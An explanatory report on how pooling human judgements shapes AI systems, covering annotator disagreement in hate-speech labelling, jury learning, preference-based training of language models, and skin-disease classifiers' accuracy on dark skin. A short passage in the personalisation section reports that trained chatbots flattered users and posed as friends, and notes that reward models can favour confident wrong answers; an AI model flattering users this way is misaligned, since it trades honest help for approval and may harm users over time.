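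The racial difference was statistically significant, but it was small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or political affiliation. The study also included a hate speech dataset, but only 18 people had labelled it, and the researchers did not compare groups there.

Pei and Jurgens used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 262 annotators with the same distribution of sex, age and race as the US population. The annotators rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did, and people in their early sixties rated them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did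 not differ significantly.

Because the pool of annotators matched the country's population, most of them came from the majority. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), 197 belonged to the racial or ethnic majority and 65 to minorities. If one group makes up 12% of the pool and gives ratings 0.29 points higher than everyone else, it raises the overall average by only 0.03 points.

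Pei and Jurgens also compared the new ratings with older scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the older scores largely reflect White people's views, but the difference in the number of ratings could produce this gap by itself. A typical comment had six or seven ratings from White annotators and, at national proportions, about one from a Black annotator. An average of several ratings is much less noisy than a single one. Given how weakly individual annotators agreed with one another, this difference alone should reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

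Maurer and colleagues also found a problem with the differences in average ratings. Each annotator rated about 50 comments, so one unusually strict person contributed about 50 high ratings. The original analysis accounted for differences between comments but not for how strict each annotator was. A group that makes up 12% of 262 people has only about 31 members, so a few strict annotators can create an apparent difference between groups. When Maurer and colleagues gave every annotator a separate baseline, no overall difference by race, age or any other characteristic remained. Their method deliberately pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so this does not prove that the groups agree.

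Some differences that depended on a comment's content did remain. Hateful words affected ratings more strongly the older the annotators were. In another dataset, there were hints that women rated comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did.

Averaging over many comments can hide these differences. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, both groups have the same average rating. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) introduces a measure that compares disagreement within and across groups for each comment before combining the results. In four datasets, gender and race consistently helped explain why annotators disagreed.

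They also found that three to five labels per comment are often too few to trace disagreement to a group, and that no more than 20 are typically needed. But the measure requires at least three annotators from a group, and a random panel of 20 will include at least three people from a group that makes up 12% of the population only 44% of the time. A project would therefore have to assign annotators from small groups deliberately.

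A person's demographic group is nevertheless a poor guide to how that person will label a message. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the individual answers of 2,614 annotators in five datasets. Adding age, gender, race and education hardly improved the predictions for annotators who were not in the training data. For annotators in the training data, an identification number helped much more than the demographic details did. Those details helped mainly when a person's combination of characteristics was unique, so the model was probably using them to identify individuals.

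A demographically matched pool is therefore only a rough substitute for a pool with the right range of views. Matching makes it more likely that someone in the pool will recognise an insult aimed at a particular group, but one member of that group cannot represent the others.

### Labels that disappear in the vote

Pandya and colleagues compared ways of combining labels in two datasets of sexist posts. In one, three annotators chose among 11 types of sexism. The researchers then compared the labels produced by majority vote, by an expert's decision, and by taking the label that the fewest annotators had chosen. Five of the types are harder to recognise or more harmful: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending explanations, and support for mistreating individual women. These made up 26% of the labels when the researchers used the least popular choice, 12% when the expert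 decided and 11% under majority vote.

In the other dataset, which had five annotators per post, 31% of the test posts were labelled sexist by majority vote and 34% by the least popular choice. The gap grew when the researchers trained models on the two sets of labels. One model, BERT, classified 31% of posts as sexist after training on the majority labels and 43% after training on the least popular ones. For a related model, RoBERTa, the figures were 28% and 49%.

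Pandya and colleagues do not recommend always using the least popular label. Doing so lets a single careless annotator decide the label, and models trained this way were less accurate even when tested on labels chosen the same way. In this study, "minority" means only the annotators who were outvoted on a post, and the datasets include no information on who they were.

To find out how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, an expert reviewed 100 disputed posts from each dataset. The expert judged the dissenting label defensible in 69% of cases in one dataset and 76% in the other. The rest were mistakes, such as missed sarcasm. Keeping every dissenting label in these datasets would therefore also keep a lot of mistakes.

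*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, all three annotators agreed that the post was harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or merely offensive. A model trained on the majority labels was 69% accurate overall, but it correctly labelled 80% of the undisputed posts and only 58% of the disputed ones.

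Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the study appears to count a prediction as right only if it matches the majority label. When two annotators say "offensive" and one says "hate speech", a model that agrees with the one who said "hate speech" is marked wrong. A randomly chosen annotator would match the majority label on such a post only 67% of the time, so 58% is less alarming than it looks. The result does show that high accuracy on easy posts is a poor guide to accuracy on contested ones.

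Annotators highlighted the words in these posts that led to their decisions, and 73% of pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. These pairs seem to have noticed the same thing and judged its severity differently, so carelessness does not explain most of the disagreement. But HateXplain does not include the annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can tell whether outvoted annotators were more often from the communities that the posts targeted.

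*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) connects the labels lost in a majority vote to social groups. It fits simple rules to each group's judgements of what is unsafe, and finds that most groups would flag some items that the majority considered safe. It proposes adding those rules to the majority's model. Because the added rules can only make the model stricter, they would help it catch insults that the majority doesn't recognise, but wouldn't stop it from flagging harmless dialect.

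### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative to majority voting is to keep the spread of labels. If one annotator in five flags a message, the developer records 0.2 instead of 0 and trains the model to predict the share of annotators who would flag it. In the insult example, the model would learn a value of about 12% instead of 1.4%. A platform could then send every message scoring above 10% to a human reviewer. But a score of 12% can mean either that one group is certain or that a few people in every group misread the message.

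The second approach is to model each annotator. One network processes the message, and a separate output for each annotator predicts how that person would label it. To make a decision, the developer has to combine the outputs, often by averaging them. Muhumuza and colleagues compared both approaches with ordinary training, using separate outputs for 106 annotators. The last column shows the models' average confidence in their wrong answers about posts on the border between hateful and offensive.

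| Training method | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, disputed "offensive" posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 71% |
| Spread of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 65% |
| Separate output for each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 50% |

Neither alternative made the model more accurate on disputed posts. The third model was less confident in its mistakes, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a human reviewer. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change how projects collect labels, for instance by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of severity.

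This is weak evidence against modelling annotators. If the test rewards agreement with the majority, a model doesn't score higher for capturing dissenting views well. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs again gives the largest group the most influence. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results. It clusters annotators who tend to agree with one another and models each cluster, which provides more examples per output than modelling individuals would. On hate speech in several languages, this outperformed other methods in most cases, while majority voting consistently did worse.

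### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues propose, also models each annotator but lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count. They built it on a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4 by five people, out of a pool of 17,280. It works as follows:

1. The developer fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example four Black women, four Hispanic men and four people of any background.
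2. For a new comment, the model predicts the rating of each annotator in the dataset, using the comment's text, the person's groups and the person's past ratings.
3. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times with different people.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. In the researchers' tests, a comment was toxic if the verdict was at least 1.

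Suppose that members of the 12% group rate the insult 4 and everyone else rates it 0. A 12-person jury at national proportions would include one or two group members. With two, the average rating would be 0.67, and the jury would not flag the insult. With three, the average would reach 1, and the jury would flag it. Because the jury averages ratings, a few strong objections can outweigh many jurors who notice nothing. Clearing a harmless dialect phrase takes more group members. If outsiders rate it 2 and group members rate it 0, seven of the 12 jurors must come from the group.

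Jury learning predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that makes the same prediction for every annotator. A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual, as in the work of Orlikowski and colleagues. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12 compared with 0.87 for White annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

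To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design a jury, then analysed 16 of the juries. The annotators in the original dataset were 74% White. On average, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large in the moderators' juries as among those annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

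These juries reversed about 14% of the ordinary model's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37% for the others. But Gordon and colleagues did not test whether the new decisions were better for the people affected, and moderators who saw different comments might have chosen different juries.

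Jury learning separates how many members of a group label data from how much their answers count, which a representative pool ties together. The pool only needs enough members of the group for the model to learn from, and the developer can set their influence afterwards. Survey weights restore national proportions, but a developer can deliberately choose a jury with different ones. A jury still cannot include anyone the project failed to recruit. Even in this large dataset, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the juror descriptions because too few annotators matched them.

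### Whose judgement should count

Every method requires somebody to decide whose judgement prevails. One argument for majority voting is that a platform's rules apply to everyone, so everyone's opinion should count equally. This argument is strongest when people understand a message in the same way but disagree about how much offence a public forum should tolerate, as many of the HateXplain annotators seem to have done. It is much weaker when most voters do not know what the message means. In the insult example, the 88% do not know what the insult means, so their votes do not show that they find it acceptable. Telling them might change their votes, as information about dialect changed the answers in the Twitter experiment. If it did, the minority would not need extra votes.

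The right way to handle disagreements about values depends on the use. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a live-streamed chat that allows no sexism, where a single objection might justify removing a message, while a large platform might want to be sure that most users would object. Gordon and colleagues suggest changing the jury with the subject, for example by adding women when a post is about women's rights. But a developer can choose jurors who hold racist views, by accident or on purpose, and a company could blame the jury for decisions that are the company's responsibility. Gordon and colleagues recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries so that users can challenge it.

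Members of the same group also disagree. A developer who reserves jury seats for Black women can draw only on the Black women in the dataset, who may disagree with one another as much as with anyone else. The software shows where each juror stands within the group, but the final verdict is a single number. Selecting jurors by sexual orientation or disability also requires records of those characteristics, which raises the same privacy concerns as collecting sensitive data to correct bias.

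Recruiting more annotators from the communities that hate speech targets means asking them to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues say that such projects should at least pay properly, warn people about the content, let them choose whether to take part and offer mental health support. Maurer and colleagues' findings suggest a way to limit the burden. Some messages are uncontroversial across groups and need few annotators, so a project could reserve the extra labels for messages on which a particular group is likely to notice something that others miss.

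## Language models trained on preferences from national samples

Chatbot developers combine many people's judgements into one, as platforms do with majority votes on hate speech. They show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which is best, and train the language model to give more answers of the kind people chose. Even if those people are a representative sample of a country, a model trained on all their choices together learns mainly what the majority wants. It can learn what the others want only if the answers shown to them included it.

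### From choices to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Training raises the scores of answers people chose above those of answers they rejected.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

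The standard formula for the second step is the Bradley–Terry model, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes in a review of the field. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then:

chance that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula that turns scores into probabilities has no term for the person choosing, so an answer gets the same score whoever reads it.

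Suppose 90% of a representative sample prefers A and 10% prefers B. The scores fit best when the formula gives a 90% probability of choosing A, so r_A − r_B = ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The reward model then ranks A first for everyone, including the people who want B. If each person makes one choice, the 95% margin on that difference is about ±0.65 with 100 people and ±0.07 with 10,000, so a larger sample only makes the ranking more certain.

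The size of the difference still reflects some people's disagreement, but the third step can erase this. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the model that maximises this gives A with odds of 9^(1/β) to 1. B still appears 10% of the time when β is 1, but only 1.2% of the time when β is 0.5, and about once in 3.5 billion answers when β is 0.1, a common setting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula and has the same solution.

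Pooled choices also reveal little about how much people care. Suppose the 90% would get 1 point more satisfaction from A, while the 10% would get 12 points more from B. If satisfaction determines choices through the formula above, the 90% choose A 73% of the time and the 10% almost never do. A wins 66% of all comparisons, yet average satisfaction would be 0.3 points higher with B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) analyses the worst cases of this kind and finds that RLHF and DPO can fall far short of the best achievable average, so pooling can fail even a developer who cares only about average satisfaction.

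### How a test at national proportions hides the loss

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. It trained a single reward model on each of several mixtures of the groups and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the model's accuracy on a test set with the same mixture as its training data.

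| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, same mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10:1 in the training data, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. A developer who tested it on a proportional sample would have found it as accurate as the model trained on equal numbers from each group.

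### PRISM and the choice of one model for everyone

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much people's preferences differ. For the UK and the US, they sought samples of 300 people each, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies and tried to include similar numbers from each region of the world. Everyone took part in English, and the full sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

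Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI system. Most then held six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven places in Asia, although rankings based on small groups were noisy.

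Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a random group of participants choose one model for everyone. Larger representative groups usually made better choices than smaller ones. The US sample as a whole preferred the models chosen by groups of 100 White Americans to those chosen by groups of 100 representative Americans, but non-White participants were worse off with them. This supports representative sampling but also shows why the national average is a poor way to judge it. No model satisfied most people, however the group was chosen. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

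In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM data from 1,113 participants predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. Some of the remaining error comes from people choosing inconsistently, so better modelling could not remove all of it.

### Community Alignment and the missing answers

People can choose only from the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether those answers vary enough. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three to include two opposing values and a balance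 between them.

Most of the prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, average preferences centred on the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Preferences looked much alike across the five countries, so most of the variation was within them.

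The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. This figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone liked the default Llama answer best. The survey also had only 60 prompts, none written by the participants.

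The lack of variety matters because developers usually collect preferences by drawing several answers independently from such models. Only 15% of sets of four answers included any that expressed traditional values, and 30% included any that expressed survival values. Suppose a bereaved person wants an answer that mentions faith, but all four are secular. Whichever one they pick will count as a preference for a secular answer, and recruiting more religious people would not correct this error.

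Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They also replaced the human choices in PRISM with those of an AI judge that always favoured a particular value, then trained models on those choices. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models expressed that value hardly more often than before. With the more varied answers, models trained by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself, beat their untrained versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the test shows that a model can learn these values from varied answers, but not that people would be happier with it.

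They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The participants came from a data-labelling platform and are separate from the YouGov samples. A subset of 2,215 participants is matched on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or region. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, compared with one person per prompt in PRISM, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

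### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

More varied answers reveal what a minority wants, but a single reward model would still lose this by averaging everyone's preferences together. One alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that this raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. They tested it in a controlled setting without noise, whereas real people are inconsistent and don't fall neatly into groups.

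Developers often don't know the groups in advance either. A 90–10 split could mean that a tenth of people always want B, or that everyone picks B a tenth of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just choices between two. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted their simulated annotators into the correct two groups by using all of each annotator's choices together, but they knew how many groups to look for, and the groups had distinct preferences.

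Even with separate rewards, developers must decide how to train one language model that serves everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the reward of the worst-off group. In each round of training, the developer finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. Suppose answer A has a reward of 10 for the majority and 0 for the minority, answer B has the reverse, and a compromise C has a reward of 7 for both. With a 90–10 split, the average rewards are 9 for A, 1 for B and 7 for C. Pooled training therefore favours A, while training for the worst-off group favours C.

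Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on three pairs of simulated groups, with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained a language model on pooled preferences, with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority. Averaged over the three pairs, it beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards but only 45% by the minority's. Training for the worst-off group raised both figures to 57%, but that version appears to have learned from equal numbers of each group. Pooled training on equal numbers scored 55% for the majority and 53% for the minority, so the method itself probably accounts for about four points of the minority's 12-point gain.

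The method also struggles with small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of the experiments and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. A smaller group provides too few comparisons to train its own reward model. They instead learn a common set of features from everyone's choices and use each group's data only to decide how much each feature counts for that group. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the earlier method. It should help most when groups share many preferences, such as for clear and correct answers, and differ on a few.

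The worst-off group is also hard to identify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reward models learn to rank pairs of answers and do not need absolute scores. Adding five points to every score in one group's reward model would not change its predictions, but the group might no longer count as worst off. Developers therefore have to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and their choice of scale can determine which groups the training helps.

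### Personalised models

A developer can avoid choosing one answer for everyone by adapting the model to each user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting preferences, mostly with simulated users. One of these users agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A reward model trained on all users' pooled data failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model for each user did capture them. The method with the best average accuracy, which combines shared and individual information, captured them only partly. Training on individual preferences also reduced performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

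Personalised reward models still learn most from common preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a dataset in which some answer styles were much more popular than others. The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Training method | Users with rare preferences | Users with common preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | 31.5% | 78.8% |
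| Personalised, inferring a hidden user type (VPL) | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Personalised, learning a profile for each user (P-RLHF) | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

PAFO first trains a separate reward model for each preference group, then trains a single model to reproduce each of those models' outputs for its own group. It needs group labels only during training. Reweighting helped much more here than in the credit study, probably because one rule suited all borrowers, whereas these users want different things. People with rare preferences are not necessarily marginalised, so the results do not show how much any particular community would gain.

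*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what real users think. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. When they chose the best of the models' first answers, they picked a model trained on their own earlier preferences 31.8% of the time, one trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5%, the generic model 22.0%, and a model given a description of the user in its prompt 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, the model trained on participants' own preferences scored about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one.

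On average, therefore, pooling diverse preferences served these participants nearly as well as personalisation. But that average could hide larger gains for people with unusual preferences, just as a national average does. PRISM's answers may also have varied too little for training to pick up differences in values. Both trained models flattered users more than the generic model did and more often presented themselves as a friend. Participants favoured this behaviour in short conversations, though it may not be good for them over months of use.

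### When the majority's answer should stand

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which introduced P-RLHF, accepts that assuming shared preferences may be reasonable for topics like factuality and safety. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a medicine needs the correct figure, whatever their background. The broad agreement among PRISM participants that answers should be factual supports this view, as does Dong and colleagues' finding that models became less safe after personalisation.

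But annotators may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. If 90% of a national sample believes a myth, training on the pooled preferences will favour the myth, so developers should check factual answers against evidence. Majority approval is also weak evidence that an answer is safe when only the people at risk would recognise the danger, as with an insult that few people outside the targeted group know.

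*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that dividing people by demographic group can replace one unfair assumption with another. Preferences in Zhang and colleagues' survey varied mostly within countries, so a separate model for India or France would still disappoint many people there. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that asking them to adopt a group's perspective was not enough to correct their biases.

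Examples of a person's own choices are a better guide, as Orlikowski and colleagues also concluded from their work on annotators. Participants in PRISM-X found it much more acceptable for a model to learn from their stated preferences or ratings (74 out of 100) than from inferences about them (53). Learning from stated preferences or ratings gives users some control over how a model treats them, but it works only for people who use the system enough to teach it.

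Pooling preferences is most unfair when the right answer depends on the user's values or circumstances, as it often does for advice on grief, religion, family conflict or raising children. A religious user who gets secular advice on grief can ask for something else, but has to do so repeatedly, while most users get what they want the first time. Personalisation suits these questions because one user's answer need not affect anyone else's.

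It does not suit rules that apply to everyone, such as whether a public chatbot may repeat slurs when users ask it to. For these rules, the developer has to decide how much weight to give a small group's objections, much as a moderator does when choosing a jury. Training for the worst-off group is one way to give those objections more weight than the group's share of the population would give them.

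## Skin disease diagnosis by doctors with an AI assistant

A medical model's output usually goes to a doctor, who decides what to do with it. A gap in care between groups of patients can therefore come from the model, from the doctor, or from how the doctor uses the model's advice. In research on skin disease, three well-known models were less accurate on dark skin, and further training on a few hundred varied images closed the gap for the two that researchers could retrain. But in a later experiment with hundreds of doctors, an assistant that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin helped primary care doctors less when the patient had dark skin.

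### How doctors grade skin tone

Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types range from the palest skin (I), which burns in the sun instead of tanning, to the darkest (VI), which does not burn. It was designed to classify how skin responds to ultraviolet light. According to *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, it began with four types for fairer skin, with two darker types added later. The scale therefore divides light skin more finely than dark skin. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (Shah, Sankhe and colleagues, 2025) tests how these divisions affect models that classify skin lesions, and recommends moving to a scale that better reflects the range of human skin tones.

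*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the Fitzpatrick scale with measured skin colour. The researchers used a questionnaire about burning and tanning to assign Fitzpatrick types to 64 patients, then measured most of these patients' skin with a colorimeter. Skin colour varied widely within the same Fitzpatrick type, especially in types IV to VI. The ten-shade Monk scale matched the measurements somewhat better, but still weakly.

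Grading skin type from photographs adds errors. When users of a mobile app guessed skin type from close-up images, they agreed with the dermatologists 56% of the time. Agreement was 80% for type VI and 36% for type IV. If such mistakes are random, they mix the groups together and make a real gap in accuracy between them look smaller.

### Why images of dark skin are scarce

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets, totalling more than 1.1 million images. Only 5.8% of the images showed the two darkest skin types, V and VI, which account for an estimated 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. Few images came with a recorded skin type, so the 5.8% figure relies mostly on a model's estimates. In a check on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another.

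Nearly all the images in the datasets came from North America, Western Europe and Australia. The datasets have grown rapidly, but mainly by adding pictures of common growths on light skin. They show a growing range of diseases on light skin but still almost none on dark skin.

A dataset can contain few images of dark skin even when it was sampled correctly. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) reports that HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia, has about one image of dark skin for every 20 of light skin. The paper notes that this may simply reflect who gets skin cancer. Melanoma, one of the most dangerous kinds, affects about 22 in 100,000 lighter-skinned people a year, compared with 0.9 in 100,000 darker-skinned people.

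Suppose 12% of a country's people have dark skin. Their share of its melanoma patients would be:

(0.12 × 0.9) / (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 22) = 0.6%

A representative sample of 10,000 melanoma patients would include about 55 people with dark skin. Even if they were half the population, they would make up only 4% of the patients. Yet melanoma is more often fatal for them, partly because doctors diagnose it later.

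Many diseases look different on dark skin, so images of light skin are a poor substitute. Redness is a main sign of infection and inflammation, but *CAMEO* (2026) explains that on skin types V and VI it often appears purple, brown or grey. Doctors learn from a similarly narrow set of examples. *Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* cites an analysis of dermatology textbooks that found dark skin in only 4% to 18% of images.

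### Further training on 656 images

The best evidence that data can close the gap comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They assembled 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They began with patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, then paired each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin, matching diagnosis, age, sex and date as far as possible. The dataset was nearly balanced, with 208 images of skin types I and II, 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of types V and VI.

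The researchers tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. They trained two of them further on the new images, but could use the third, ModelDerm, only through a website. In the table, "light" means types I and II and "dark" means types V and VI.

| Model | AUC, light | AUC, dark | Cancers missed, light | Cancers missed, dark | AUC after further training, light | AUC after further training, dark |
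|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 59% | 88% | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 31% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 98% | 94% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The models had achieved AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test images. On the new images of dark skin, DeepDerm did no better than guessing. The HAM10000 model missed nearly every cancer in both groups, because the threshold that suited its original images was far too high for the new ones.

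Some of the difference comes from the mix of diseases rather than skin tone. The two groups had almost the same number of cancers, but 32 of the 48 on dark skin were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When the researchers removed uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 for light skin and 0.70 for dark). The gaps for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the HAM10000 model (0.75 and 0.62) remained, but only 16 cancers on dark skin were left, so these figures are imprecise.

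The researchers used 60% of the images to train the models further, 20% to choose the best version and 20% to test it, and repeated this with 20 random splits. About 390 training images were enough to close the gap, probably because the models had already learned much of the task from their original data. Both models also improved on light skin, which suggests that they were adapting to Stanford's photographs as well as to dark skin. But they improved more on dark skin. DeepDerm's AUC rose by 0.24 for dark skin and 0.11 for light skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose by 0.20 and 0.02. Some of the extra gain on dark skin may have come from training on rare cancers that the original datasets lacked.

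Daneshjou and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make DeepDerm perform more evenly without adding images. None narrowed the gap. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), concludes that such methods cannot correct the bias without diverse data. This is plausible but slightly stronger than the test supports, because the methods were designed to equalise performance across image sources, such as particular hospitals and online collections, and used no information about skin tone.

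More varied data will not always be enough, as the persistent gaps in chest X-rays showed. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin imaging, cites the Stanford study in support of designing datasets deliberately but warns that demographic balance alone does not remove bias. The mix of diseases, the type of camera and how doctors confirmed each diagnosis also matter.

### Labels confirmed by biopsy

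Every diagnosis in the Stanford dataset came from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the lesion. Many other datasets rely on diagnoses by dermatologists who saw only a photograph. To find out how much this difference matters, Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to classify the images without the biopsy results, and took the majority vote.

Among common diseases, the dermatologists' vote identified 93% of the cancers on light skin but only 62% of those on dark skin. They wrongly called 39% of benign lesions malignant on light skin, but only 21% on dark skin. Their AUC was almost the same on light skin (0.80) and dark skin (0.81), so they seem to have ranked the lesions about equally well but been less ready to call them malignant on dark skin. Labels made this way would be systematically wrong for dark-skinned patients, although the 62% figure is based on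 only 16 cancers. As with the cost labels in the care study, collecting more images labelled this way would not correct the error, and testing a model against the same labels would not reveal it.

Daneshjou and colleagues cite another study in which a melanoma model trained on dermatologists' visual judgements performed significantly worse than one trained on biopsy results. They suggest that biopsy labels may also explain why the HAM10000 model had the highest AUC of the three models before further training, since a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in its data. The two models given further training on the Stanford images then ranked lesions on dark skin more accurately than the three dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.62 when the test included uncommon diseases.

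Doctors biopsy a lesion only when it looks suspicious, so datasets labelled by biopsy leave out cancers that no doctor suspected. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, these datasets will leave out more of them, and the ones they include will be those that were easier to notice.

### Judging a dataset by its predictions

Morales-Forero and colleagues argue that matching a population's proportions says little about how well a model trained on the data will work for each group. They propose measuring "predictive representativity" instead:

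PR = M(group) − M(whole population)

M is a performance measure that experts choose for the task, such as the share of cancers the model finds. The model passes if PR stays within an agreed tolerance for every chosen measure. Before using the model in a new country, its developers should repeat the calculation with patients from that country.

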